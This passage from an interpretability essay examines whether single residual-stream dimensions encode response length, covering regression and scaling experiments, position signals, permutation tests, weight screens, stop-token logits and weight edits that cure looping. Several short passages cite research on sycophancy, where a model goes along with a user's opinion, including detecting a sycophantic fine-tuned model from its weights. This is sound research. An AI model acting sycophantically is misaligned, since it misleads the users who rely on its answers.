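| Fine-tuned, Length | 1,380 (0.39) | 371 (0.38) | 2,741 (0.37) | 4,372 (0.28) | 4,698 (0.25) | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned, Priming | 371 (0.40) | 2,741 (0.39) | 1,380 (0.34) | 4,372 (0.31) | 1,419 (0.26) | 0.21 |

In the original model, the No-constraint and Length prompts share their top three units, but the Priming prompt has an entirely different top five. After fine-tuning, units 371, 2,741 and 1,380 are the top three for every prompt. Moon and colleagues take the overlap between Priming and fine-tuning as a sign that giving detailed length information in the prompt works like implicit fine-tuning.

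None of these units holds nearly all the information. Knowing unit 371, which has an $R^2$ of 0.38, reduces the typical error in guessing the step by about 21%, since $\sqrt{1-0.38} \approx 0.79$. Knowing the full vector, which has an $R^2$ of 0.99, reduces it by 90%. Fine-tuning seems to spread the information out more than it concentrates it. With Priming, the best unit's $R^2$ barely changes (0.38 to 0.40), while the average for units 6 to 30, calculated from the table, rises from roughly 0.04 to 0.18.

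### Scaling the units

To test whether the top units control length, Moon and colleagues multiplied them by a factor $s$ at every generated token. In terms of the residual stream, if $a_i$ is what the second attention block writes to dimension $i$, the edit is

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + (s-1)\,a_i.$$

The edit scales only one block's contribution to dimension $i$, leaving the starting vector and the first layer's updates to that dimension unchanged. It differs from ablating the dimension, and it doesn't test whether the accumulated value $x_i$ predicts or controls length. The paper also has no regressions on single entries of the stream itself. Positive and negative factors of the same size don't change the stream equally, since $s = 10$ adds $9a_i$ while $s = -10$ subtracts $11a_i$.

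Length error is the difference between the compression ratio of the model's summary and that of the reference, so 0 means the right length and a positive number means too long. With the Priming prompt, positive factors gave shorter summaries and negative factors gave longer ones. Scaling only the best unit consistently changed the length. With the other two prompts, positive factors did not shorten the summaries. After fine-tuning, the effect appeared in both directions with all three prompts. Scaling the units with the lowest $R^2$ had no significant effect on length in any setting.

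In one example from the paper, the unedited model with Priming summarised a 22-word source in 7 words. Scaling the ten best units by 5 or 10 shortened the summary to 6 words. Scaling them by −5 gave 10 words, and −10 gave 19, which is the whole source except the three words before the player's name.

Scaling the lowest-ranked units is a weaker control than it appears, because multiplication changes a unit's value by a large amount only if that value is already large. If a top unit typically has a value of 0.5 and a bottom unit 0.005, scaling both by 10 moves the first by 4.5 and the second by 0.045. In the printed example, scaling the ten lowest-ranked units left the summary identical at every factor, but a negligible change would have the same result. A fairer control would move random units with near-zero $R^2$ by the same absolute amount as the top units.

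Moon and colleagues also claim that scaling changes length without losing information. Their main measure is Rouge-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with the reference. With Priming in the original model, scaling the top units raised Rouge-L, but Moon and colleagues attribute this to a better match in length. Rouge-L therefore can't distinguish an edit that changes only length from one that also changes content. Human ratings of informativeness are more useful. On a five-point scale, scaling by 10 lowered them from 3.70 to 3.63 in the original model and from 3.31 to 3.19 in the fine-tuned one. These losses are small, and shorter summaries can be expected to contain a little less information.

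Large negative factors can also break the output. With the ten best units scaled by −10, one 9-word summary became "S." and another became a long string of word fragments without spaces. The average length at −10 therefore mixes genuinely longer summaries with broken ones.

Moon and colleagues took the units they had found in summarisation and scaled them in two tasks that don't involve deleting words from a source: translating from English to German and writing the final sentence of a five-sentence story. They report that length changed in both tasks without a loss of quality, which is a good argument that the units do more than control how much of a sentence to copy.

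### Tokens written or tokens planned?

An activation vector recorded partway through a response could encode at least three length-related numbers: the tokens written so far ($t$), the response's final length ($T$), and the tokens still to come ($T - t$). Only $T$ and $T - t$ involve a plan, but regression on the generation step strongly favours units that encode $t$.

Suppose that half of a model's responses are 10 tokens long and half are 20, with one vector recorded per token. Take three ideal units, each carrying one of these numbers without any noise. The best possible prediction of the generation step from each unit would score:

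| What the unit carries | $R^2$ for the generation step |
|---|---|
| Tokens written so far | 1.00 |
| Tokens still to come | 0.45 |
| Total length | 0.18 |

A unit that perfectly recorded the planned length would score lower than a mediocre token counter. Unit 371, which scored 0.38, could be a noisy counter, a fairly good countdown or something else that changes gradually over a sentence.

Single dimensions track position. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fed random strings of 1,000 tokens to several models and averaged the hidden states, so that only the effect of position remained. They fitted a smooth curve to each dimension and kept those whose curve consistently rose or fell with position in more than a quarter of the layers. This usually left dozens or hundreds of dimensions.

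The signal comes mainly from the causal mask, the rule that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, an attention head that spreads its weight evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/50 at position 50 and 1/70 at position 70. If the first token has a distinctive vector, the head's output contains less of that vector at each later position. In Mistral-7B, Yu and colleagues cut a block of 200 tokens off from the text before it, and the values of position dimension 213 changed sharply. Changing the position numbers the model receives for those tokens had only a minor effect. The signal can appear right after the first attention block, which would explain why Moon and colleagues could predict the step so well from early attention outputs.

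For Llama-2-13B-Chat, Yu and colleagues selected dimension 4,283, which is not among the 15 units in the table above. Those units could still track position, because the procedure selected only one dimension. It kept the ten smoothest candidates and then chose the one whose scaling worked best on a retrieval task.

The scaling experiment doesn't rule out a counter either. A model told to write nine tokens has to track how many it has written, and if scaling makes that count too high, the model should stop early. If a unit's value is proportional to $t$, the number of tokens written so far, multiplying it by 10 should therefore shorten the summary. If the value is proportional to the total length $T$ or the remaining length $T - t$, the same edit should indicate that more tokens remain and lengthen the summary. Moon and colleagues observed shorter summaries, which is consistent with a counter.

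This argument assumes that the unit's value is 0 when the quantity is 0. With a constant offset, the direction could reverse, and the paper doesn't report how the values change over a response. Still, two other results are consistent with the unit being a counter. Positive scaling had no shortening effect with the No-constraint prompt, which gives the model no number to compare a count with. However, it also had no shortening effect with the Length prompt, which does give a number. Scaling only the first generated token also failed to control length, although one might expect a plan to matter most at the start.

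Position alone would not explain why unit 371 is prominent in the original model only with Priming, since a pure counter should work equally well with every prompt. The model may make its count more explicit when it needs one, or the unit may combine the count with the target.

A better experiment would hold the step fixed. We could take the eighth token of every response that has at least eight and test whether a dimension predicts $T$. The step would then be the same for every vector, so it couldn't explain the prediction. The prompt's length still could, because a token's position in the whole text is the prompt's length plus eight, and longer sources tend to get longer summaries. The regression should therefore include the prompt's length as a predictor, or the prompts should all be equally long. To tell a total from a countdown, we would then follow the dimension through single responses,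 where $T$ stays constant and $T - t$ falls by one at every token. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear probe can decode information about the total length from the prompt, before the response begins, in three models of 7–8 billion parameters. But such a probe uses the whole vector, not a single dimension.

Editing a position dimension can also have side effects that have little to do with length. Yu and colleagues' edit to dimension 4,283 of Llama-2-13B-Chat cut the model's average accuracy at looking up values in a long list from 71.0% to 53.9%. The equivalent edit improved retrieval in most of the other models they tested. Position dimensions influence which parts of the text a model attends to, so editing one could change the length of a summary by changing what the model copies from its source.

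### A null for the best of 5,120

Even if no unit were related to length, the highest $R^2$ among 5,120 independent units would typically be about $14/n$, for an ordinary linear regression on $n$ independent responses. With 1,000 responses that is about 0.014. With 100 responses it is about 0.14, which is higher than the 0.11 of the best No-constraint unit. A researcher who tested 100 prompts could therefore easily mistake noise for a real relationship of that strength.

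Real units are correlated with one another, so a permutation test is safer than the formula. For total length it works like this:

1. Score every unit and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the lengths among the prompts. Each prompt keeps its whole vector and receives another prompt's length.
3. Repeat the entire search on the shuffled data and record the highest score again.
4. Do this 1,000 times. If $k$ shuffles match or beat the real score, the p-value is $(k+1)/1001$.

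Step 3 is the most important because shuffling the data and rescoring only the winning unit would ignore that it was selected from 5,120 units. Keeping the vectors whole preserves the correlations between units. If the data include several kinds of task, the shuffle should stay within each kind. Otherwise, a unit that only distinguishes essays from sums would pass the test.

When the target is the generation step, treating each token as an independent observation exaggerates the evidence, because neighbouring tokens have similar vectors. Almost any unit that drifts over a short sentence will correlate with the step within that sentence. One solution is to reverse the step numbers in a random half of the responses. This preserves the drift within each response, so a unit correlates more strongly with the original step numbers than with the altered ones only if it tends to drift in the same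 direction in every response.

Moon and colleagues report no such test, but selection alone is unlikely to explain their top units. They had between 13,000 and 31,000 vectors for each model and prompt, and even if we count only 1,000 independent responses, 0.38 is far above 0.014. They also scored the networks on the 10% of the data held out from training, which removes much of the advantage of fitting noise, though the paper doesn't say whether tokens from the same summary could appear in both the training and held-out data. The same three units ranked highest with Priming before and after fine-tuning, a match that would happen about once in 22 billion tries if both sets of three were drawn at random from 5,120 units.

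These units have a real statistical relationship with the step, but the null test doesn't show why. A unit that tracks position would pass it as easily as one that encodes a plan. The top score is also biased upwards, because the search favours units that happened to do well on this sample. An unbiased estimate of a unit's strength requires new prompts.

### Two other ways to choose

A simpler selector compares averages. We collect vectors from short and long responses and compute, for each dimension,

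$$d_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{long}} - \mu_i^{\text{short}}}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average of dimension $i$ in each group and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation within the groups. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ matters in models with outlier dimensions. Suppose one dimension differs by 2 between the groups but has a standard deviation of 10, and another differs by 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The raw difference ranks the first one higher. But its $d$ is only 0.2, so the groups overlap almost completely, while the second has a $d$ of 2 and separates them well.

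If we take all the vectors at the end of the prompt, this comparison avoids the main problem with the generation step, because the model hasn't written anything yet. It still misses dimensions that are high for medium-length responses and low for short and long ones. It also scores each dimension separately, so ten dimensions that carry the same signal will all rank highly.

A sparse classifier considers the dimensions together. It predicts a label $y$ (+1 for long, −1 for short) and pays a penalty for every weight it uses:

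$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_j(w\cdot x_j+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|.$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes more weights to exactly 0, and we select the dimensions whose weights remain nonzero. When two dimensions carry the same signal, the classifier often keeps one and drops the other, and the choice can depend on small random variations in the data. The classifier can also keep a dimension that contains no information about length. If dimension 1 is length plus topic and dimension 2 is topic alone, the classifier can use $x_1 - x_2$ to recover length. It would then select both, although dimension 2 has the same average in short and long responses. A dimension with values 100 times larger needs a weight 100 times smaller for the same effect, so its penalty is also 100 times smaller. This favours outlier dimensions unless we standardise the dimensions first.

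In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use such a classifier to find what they call Behavioral Anchor Coordinates. Across 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, they study repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, where it goes along with the user's stated opinion. Each coordinate is an MLP neuron in a particular layer, not a residual-stream dimension. The researchers select a set of these neurons and compress it into a few combined axes.

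They run the selection on two kinds of measurement. The first is the neuron's activation. The second is its share of what the feed-forward block writes. If neuron $j$ contributes the vector $u_j$ and all the contributions add up to $m$, that share is

$$\nu_j = \frac{u_j \cdot m}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The shares of all the neurons add up to almost exactly 1, and a neuron that works against the overall update has a negative one. A neuron can be active whenever the behaviour occurs and still contribute very little to the update, so a search on activations alone may find bystanders.

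The same idea would be useful for Moon and colleagues' units. An attention output $a$ adds $a_i$ to dimension $i$, so the dimension's share of the update is $a_i^2/\lVert a\rVert^2$. Reporting this share for unit 371 and the lowest-ranked units would show whether the scaling experiment compared edits of similar size.

Repetition can also affect any search based on length, because a model stuck in a loop keeps generating text until it reaches the token limit. In a dataset with many such failures, both selectors would rank repetition units among the best predictors of long responses.

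### Older and newer models

Moon and colleagues take their regression method from *Why Neural Translations Are the Right Length*, a 2016 study by Shi, Knight and Yuret that looked for length information in the memory cells of recurrent translation networks. Moon and colleagues report that the study failed to find single units related to length, though several units could still share a count. The result is also limited evidence about transformers, because a recurrent network has to carry any count forward in its state, while attention can work out the position again at every token.

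Moon and colleagues' own results provide the first evidence that the effect does not generalise to newer models. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, which use standard multi-head attention, scaling the top units changed the length of summaries without any fine-tuning. The other models they tested this way use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values to save memory. Scaling did not control length effectively in those models until they were fine-tuned on the task. Yet the generation step can be predicted from the second attention block in Llama-3-8B about as well as in Llama-2 (0.97–0.98 across the prompts), so the information was present even though editing the units that best predicted it didn't work without fine-tuning. The researchers could not say why, and the two groups of models differ in many ways besides the type of attention. The researchers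 also leave open whether the method works in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks.

The closest thing to a replication on a newer model involves far more than one unit. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) scores neurons by their influence on a reward that depends only on output length. Scaling up the top 1% in DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, gradually shortened its responses. Selecting neurons by their effect on total length avoids the problem with the generation step, but the result gives no reason to think that any one of them would be enough.

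*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), another study of reasoning models, suggests that the second layer may be the wrong place to look for planned length. It compared the sparse-autoencoder features most active in responses under 1,000 tokens with those most active in responses over 8,000. The two groups were poorly separated in early layers and increasingly distinct in middle and late ones. A simple position signal should already be visible early, so the later separation probably reflects something else, perhaps problem difficulty or reasoning style. These features are directions, though, and the comparison did not test any single dimension.

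Published findings also appear to conflict on whether models represent length at all. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' trouble with instructions such as "write 100 words" to the lack of an internal representation of length. One of the models it studies is Qwen2.5-7B, yet Moon and colleagues predicted the generation step from the second attention block of a model of the same family and size with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The two claims are compatible if the model represents its position in tokens but can't convert this into a word count or a plan for when to stop. Zhang and colleagues trained their models to count the words in their own outputs while also rewarding them for hitting a target length, and scores on three length benchmarks rose by an average of 20.92 points.

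## Finding candidate dimensions from the weights

A search through activations needs many responses, and its result depends on the prompts used. The weights are the same for every prompt, so a researcher can inspect them without running the model. They show how strongly a dimension connects to the rest of the network, but not which values it takes. Only the embedding and the unembedding, which have one row per token, connect the dimension directly to words.

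### What the weights show about one dimension

For dimension $i$, the model stores four kinds of number:

- **The gain** $g_i$ in each normalisation step. With two steps per layer and one before the unembedding, a 32-layer model has 65 gains for each dimension.
- **The reading weights**, which are row $i$ of every matrix that takes the normalised vector as input: query, key, value and the first MLP matrix.
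- **The writing weights**, which are column $i$ of every matrix that adds to the stream: the attention output and the second MLP matrix.
- **The unembedding column**, which holds one weight $W_{t,i}$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary.

The usual summary of a row or column is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a reading matrix $M$, the strength with which a block reads dimension $i$ is

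$$\rho_i = |g_i|\sqrt{\sum_j M_{ij}^2}.$$

The gain and the row mean little separately because we can absorb the gain into the row, as in the rotation argument. For example, a dimension with a gain of 0.2 and a row norm of 3 is read less strongly (0.2 × 3 = 0.6) than one with a gain of 1 and a row norm of 0.8 (1 × 0.8 = 0.8).

$\rho_i$ measures sensitivity per unit of $x_i/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, so a dimension with a high $\rho_i$ has hardly any effect if it stays near 0. The norm also leaves out what the weights connect to, so a dimension that matters for closing brackets can have the same norm as one that matters for ending answers. Following the connections through the middle of the network is difficult too, because attention patterns and MLP activations depend on the input.

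### Flagging large norms

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, screened the attention weights of 11 pretrained models this way. Their procedure has three steps:

1. In each layer, take the query, key, value and output matrices. For each matrix, compute the norm of the weights attached to every residual-stream dimension.
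2. Flag a dimension if its norm is more than four standard deviations above the average for that matrix.
3. Call the dimension persistent if the same type of matrix flags it in at least three layers.

The norms are computed from the stored matrices, without the gains. The table gives the number of persistent dimensions in the six models for which it was reported.

| Model | Dimensions | Query | Key | Value | Output | At least one |
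|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| RoBERTa-base | 768 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| LLaMA-1-7B | 4,096 | 21 | 51 | 2 | 15 | 52 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4,096 | 33 | 52 | 1 | 17 | 54 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 4,096 | 87 | 98 | 44 | 43 | 164 |

So the screen keeps only 1% to 4% of the thousands of dimensions. It flags some of these in every layer. In LLaMA-2-7B, it flags dimension 2,533 in the query matrices of all 32 layers, the output matrices of 13 and the key matrices of 12. Dimension 1,512 of the same model is mainly a writing target, flagged in the output matrices of all 32 layers but in the query matrices of only three and the key matrices of only two. The screen also flags dimension 3,840 of LLaMA-1-7B in the output matrix of every layer. Dewage and colleagues call such dimensions candidate "write channels".

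Chance is a poor explanation for this persistence. If the norms followed a bell curve, an average of about 0.13 of the 4,096 dimensions would pass the threshold in each matrix, or one false flag for every eight matrices. The chance that a model would contain any dimension that passes in three of 32 independent layers is only a few in a million. But this calculation assumes that the layers are random and independent. Dewage and colleagues list shuffled and randomly initialised weights as controls for future work on a related analysis of single large entries, and the same controls would be useful here.

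None of their ablations removes a persistent dimension, so they do not show what one does. The most dramatic ablation removed 112,458 singular values, about a third of the total, from the attention matrices of Mistral-7B. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 81.4% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. But each singular value belongs to a direction that generally mixes all the dimensions.

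They also found that large weights are not necessarily important ones. In LLaMA-3-8B, they removed 7,013 singular values that their method had classed as unremarkable, all from the value matrices. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.0% to 25.4%, again the level of guessing. Zeroing the 98,866 largest entries of the value matrices lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points.

Like the kurtosis test, the screen uses no labels, so it can't tell a length dimension from one that every block needs for routine computation. It also leaves out the MLP blocks and the unembedding, so it would never flag a dimension that the MLP blocks write and only the unembedding reads, even though this is the shortest route to the token that ends a response.

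### A push on the stop token

The unembedding column is the easiest part to interpret because each of its weights corresponds to a known token. If dimension $i$ has a normalised value of 2 just before the unembedding, a gain of 1.5 and a weight of 0.1 for the end-of-text token, it adds $2 \times 1.5 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ to that token's logit.

Adding $\delta$ to one token's logit multiplies the odds of that token by $e^\delta$, here 1.35. If the model would otherwise stop with probability $p = 0.01$ at every token, the new probability is

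$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\delta}} = \frac{0.0135}{0.99+0.0135} \approx 0.0135.$$

With a constant stop probability, the expected number of tokens until the response ends is $1/p$. It falls from 100 to about 74.

Nothing in this example represents length. The dimension's value could be 2 at every token of every response, and then it would not predict which responses are long. Yet ablating the dimension would lengthen the average answer by about a third, and the text might stay fluent. An experimenter who measured only the effect of the edit would report a length dimension. In the terms used earlier, this dimension passes the test of control and perhaps that of specificity, but fails the test of reading.

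A real model's probability of stopping varies through the text. In the middle of a sentence it is close to zero, and multiplying it by 1.35 leaves it there. Suppose a model can stop only at the end of each 50-token paragraph, and does so half the time. The same push raises that probability from 50% to 57%, and the expected length falls from 100 to 87 tokens. The effect also depends on how the software samples tokens. Most systems first divide the logits by a number called the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.6 a push of 0.3 becomes 0.5. If the stop probability at that temperature is a constant 1% before the push, the expected length falls from 100 to 61 tokens.

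A dimension normally affects other tokens too, and only the differences count, because adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. If $n_i$ is the normalised value and $p_s$ the model's current probability for token $s$, the exact sensitivity of the stop token is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_{\text{stop}}}{\partial n_i} = g_i\Big(W_{\text{stop},i}-\sum_s p_s W_{s,i}\Big).$$

A weight of 0.1 for the stop token has no effect if the likely alternatives also have a weight of 0.1. A researcher could approximate the sum over alternatives by an average over the vocabulary and rank all dimensions by the result without running the model. This would be a sensible way to find dimensions that directly influence stopping. But every dimension has some weight for the stop token, so some dimension will always rank first, even if the model doesn't represent length anywhere.

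### Dimension 275

In a forum study of a GPT-2-scale model, dimension 275 had a recognisable unembedding column. The model had 768 residual-stream dimensions and 11 layers, and the study followed its first 600 training steps. By the end of those steps, dimension 275 was strongly negative at most positions. If the residual-stream vector pointed entirely in the negative direction of this dimension, the model would predict each token at roughly its overall frequency in the training text, which is the best guess without any information from the context. MLP neurons could therefore signal uncertainty by pushing dimension 275 further down, and confidence by pushing it up.

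The study traces this role to an accident of initialisation. The token for "the" made up 3.4% of the training text, and its random starting vector had its most extreme value, −3.72, on dimension 275. In the first step, tokens that often follow "the", which tend to be common, received lower unembedding weights on that dimension. In the second step, MLP neurons learned to push the stream towards common tokens, which mostly meant pushing dimension 275 down. After that step, 98% of the activations had moved in the negative direction, and the cycle repeated. With a different random start, another dimension would presumably have taken on the role.

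Even here, the combination that best reproduced the token frequencies put only about half its weight on dimension 275, and a quarter each on dimensions 360 and 573. Dimension 360 favoured tokens that begin a document, and dimension 573 favoured tokens that continue a word.

The evidence covers only the beginning of training, and the model had no output bias, a separate set of numbers that could have stored the token frequencies directly. The study did not test how overwriting the dimension affects generated text, but pushing it down should move the stop token's probability towards its overall frequency. This would make stopping less likely where the model was about to finish and slightly more likely in the middle of a sentence. Response length would therefore change even though the dimension tracks confidence. For any candidate length dimension, it is therefore useful to check whether its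 unembedding column mostly follows token frequency.

### Two repairs of a looping model

Language models have recently started to do this kind of inspection. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) at MIT gave the weights of several networks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

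Only Claude identified a behaviour from weights alone. The task was to say which of two fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 270M was sycophantic. Claude succeeded in all six runs, two on each of three pairs, by finding attention heads that copied answer labels. Kundu had given Claude the embedding and the vocabulary, which connect weights to words and may have made the task easier. Astra failed in all four attempts with only the weights, but succeeded on all three pairs once it could inspect attention patterns.

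The most relevant result on length comes from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba with 1,024 residual-stream dimensions. When it reasons before answering, it tends to write "Wait" and repeat the same steps until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and test its edits on up to 50 batches of practice problems. It traced the loops to one direction that the MLP blocks of layers 15 and 19 write to the stream, and subtracted this direction from the writing weights of 64 MLP neurons in each layer.

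Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. This is exactly the number of writing weights in two layers with 64 neurons each and 1,024 writing weights per neuron, so the edit touches all 1,024 residual-stream dimensions rather than a single one.

Claude received the same model and budgets of 10, 25 or 50 batches of 64 problems. Kundu's practice tool also returned average activations for each layer, so Claude had information that Astra may not have had. It found the same failure but edited the output instead:

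- **All logits.** It multiplied the gains of the final normalisation step by 0.6 or 0.68. This scales every logit by the same factor, so it works like a higher temperature. With a factor of 0.6, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 becomes sampling at 1.0. The penalty on tokens that have already appeared also becomes stronger, rising from 1.5 to 2.5.
- **A few tokens.** With 25 and 50 batches, it reduced the unembedding rows for variants of "Wait" and enlarged the row for the marker that ends the reasoning. With 10 batches, a software fault prevented it from saving such an edit, and it achieved a similar effect by changing what the last four layers write.

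Kundu also tested the otherwise unedited model with only the final gains changed, to separate the effects of the two parts. The table includes GSM8K (school-level word problems) and IFEval (instruction following). All values are percentages.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers at the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited (Takehi and colleagues) | 7.9 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 93.0 |
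| Astra's edit, 50 batches | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 33.1 |
| Unedited (Kundu) | 6.7 | 11.6 | 22.2 | 93.3 |
| Claude's edit, 10 batches | 51.4 | 67.4 | 48.9 | 39.1 |
| Claude's edit, 25 batches | 55.2 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 28.8 |
| Claude's edit, 50 batches | 58.1 | 68.2 | 54.2 | 32.7 |
| Final gains × 0.6 only | 22.1 | 42.7 | 45.8 | 76.9 |
| Final gains × 0.68 only | 20.9 | 39.4 | 52.2 | 79.0 |

The gains alone account for about a third of the improvement on MATH-500, about half on GSM8K and nearly all of it on IFEval. Most of the remaining improvement in mathematics comes from changing the scores of a few tokens. In the run with 50 batches, Claude changed the 1,024 final gains and five unembedding rows, for a total of 6,144 weights.

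This is the stop-token example in a real model. Every MATH-500 answer that the unedited model finished was correct, so its low benchmark score came from how rarely it finished. Raising the score of one marker and lowering that of "Wait" sharply reduced the share of answers that ran to the limit, without editing anything that represents how long an answer should be. Both studies also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and neither found an edit that helped.

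Looping and excessive length were also partly separate problems. After Claude's edits, only 1–7% of MATH-500 answers ended in a repetition, but 29–39% still reached the token limit, mostly with long reasoning that didn't repeat. Multiplying the gains by 0.6 without the token edits reduced looping from 90% to 28%, but 77% of answers still reached the limit. A higher temperature stopped the exact repetition, but the model then rambled.

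### Why a successful edit does not locate the cause

In a loop of this kind, something in the middle layers raises the score of "Wait", the model writes "Wait", and the new text then influences the next pass through those layers. Interrupting any of these steps can stop the loop. Astra intervened in the middle layers and Claude at the output. Both edits worked, so we can't infer from success alone which of these places, if either, contains the original fault.

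Temperature also contributes to the loops, though it isn't stored in the weights. When Kundu ran the unedited model at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6, its MATH-500 score rose from 7.8% to 19.6%. With the reasoning mode switched off, none of 256 answers to four easy prompts reached the limit. We could therefore attribute the loops to a direction, a few tokens, the temperature or the reasoning mode, and support each claim with a successful intervention.

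Kundu also compared the average activations of answers that looped with those of answers that finished. The difference was nearly perpendicular to the output vectors that Claude had edited, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.06, compared with about 0.03 typically for two random vectors in 1,024 dimensions. However, this difference is an uncertain signature of looping, because it also reflected ordinary reasoning and how hard the problems were. Claude had decided against removing it for that reason.

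The layers that most affect a behaviour when switched off can differ from the best layers to edit. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma 4 models that get stuck when listing things such as the 88 constellations. In the smallest model, switching off one layer at a time affected the repeated token most in layers 13 to 15. But the edits that best prevented loops changed one MLP neuron in layer 10 and another in layer 12. The later layers seem to finalise the choice of the repeated token, while the earlier ones affect whether the model enters the loop.

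Their method also identified different layers and neurons for different responses. They analysed six further looping responses per model, and the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they had originally selected. In one model, the neuron rankings from two responses to the same prompt had an average correlation of only 0.056. Even with an unreliable method, testing enough candidates and keeping the ones that work can produce useful edits, and theirs reduced loops on new prompts and random seeds from 46 to 12 out of 384.

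Lazaridis and colleagues tested whether the chosen components were special by making the same edits to an equal number of random components in the same layer. Editing the chosen components worked better in some models and settings. In the 26-billion-parameter model, and in the smallest model with reasoning switched on, there was no distinguishable difference between the chosen and random edits, so there is little reason to think that the chosen components cause the loops in those cases.

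Finding a good edit doesn't require understanding the model either. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that Salloum and Ali used the published logs of Astra's work to build an optimisation method without a language model, and that it improved on Astra's repair with fewer runs of the model. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit which raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding. Likewise, if someone tries hundreds of candidate dimensions from a weight screen and finds one that shortens answers, they still have to show that the dimension represents length.

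## Ablating one dimension and reading the result

When a search through activations or weights finds a candidate dimension $i$, the obvious test is to overwrite its value while the model writes and see whether the responses get longer or shorter. The edit takes one line of code, but the result is harder to interpret because it depends on what replaces the value, which layers and token positions the edit covers, and how it affects the rest of the network.

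### Finding the writers and the readers

Since the residual stream is a running sum, the value of a dimension splits exactly into what each component wrote to it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this decomposition for the whole final vector. For one dimension after layer $L$ it is

$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h a_i^{(l,h)} + m_i^{(l)}\Big),$$

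where $x_i^{(0)}$ is the starting value, $a_i^{(l,h)}$ is what attention head $h$ of layer $l$ writes and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what that layer's feed-forward block writes. Any fixed bias is one more term. A researcher can use the split to locate the dimension's role:

1. Choose pairs of prompts that differ only in the length they ask for, such as one sentence or five paragraphs about photosynthesis.
2. Record $x_i$ after every block at the last token of each prompt, and split it into its terms.
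3. Subtract the short prompt's terms from the long prompt's, to see which components write the difference.
4. Run the long prompt again with $x_i$ held at the short prompt's value, at one layer at a time, and note the layers where this shortens the response.

Step 3 matters because the component that writes most of a value may not write the part that varies. In this invented example, the feed-forward block of layer 2 writes nearly all of the value, but a head in layer 11 writes the difference.

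| Written by | Long prompt | Short prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Layer 2, feed-forward | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 11, head 4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Everything else | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Total | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

We can carry out step 4 in two ways, which locate different things. Suppose only layer 20 uses the signal from layer 11. If we overwrite $x_i$ in the stream, an edit after layer 5 does nothing, because the two prompts still have the same value there and layer 11 writes its signal later. Edits after layers 11 to 19 shorten the response, but an edit after layer 20 does not, because layer 20 has already read the signal. The edit therefore works from the layer that writes the signal until just before the last layer that reads it. We can instead leave the stream alone and change only the copy that one layer reads. Then only the edit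 at layer 20 works, which is where the behaviour first depends on the dimension. If layers 20 and 23 both read the signal, hiding it from only one of them may change nothing, so it helps to hide it from progressively larger groups of layers too.

The edit also has to cover the right tokens. An edit at the last prompt token alone may lose its effect as soon as the model starts writing, because every new token can attend to the prompt again, including the words "five paragraphs".

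Profiles of an effect across layers can mislead. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, swapped parts of the internal state of Qwen3.6-27B between prompts to find where information such as a passage's language reaches the position at which the model answers. An early version of the analysis found the wrong starting layer because it always read the result at a late layer, so early swaps had to survive many more layers than late ones. Reading each swap three to five layers later made them comparable, and the effect at layer 39 was then at least 17 times larger than at any layer below the middle layers where it was concentrated. The peak was clear only on measures that distinguish the top few ranks. It almost disappeared on a percentile scale, which barely separates rank 1 from rank 25.

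Both problems apply to length. We can measure length only when the response ends, so the effect of an edit at an early layer must persist through more layers to be detected. A second readout a few layers after the edit, such as a probe's prediction of length, would help. The token limit also compresses differences between long responses, just as the percentile scale compresses differences between high ranks.

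### What to put in its place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines most of the common replacements for whole components of a model. They carry over to a single dimension:

| Method | New value of dimension $i$ | What the edit removes |
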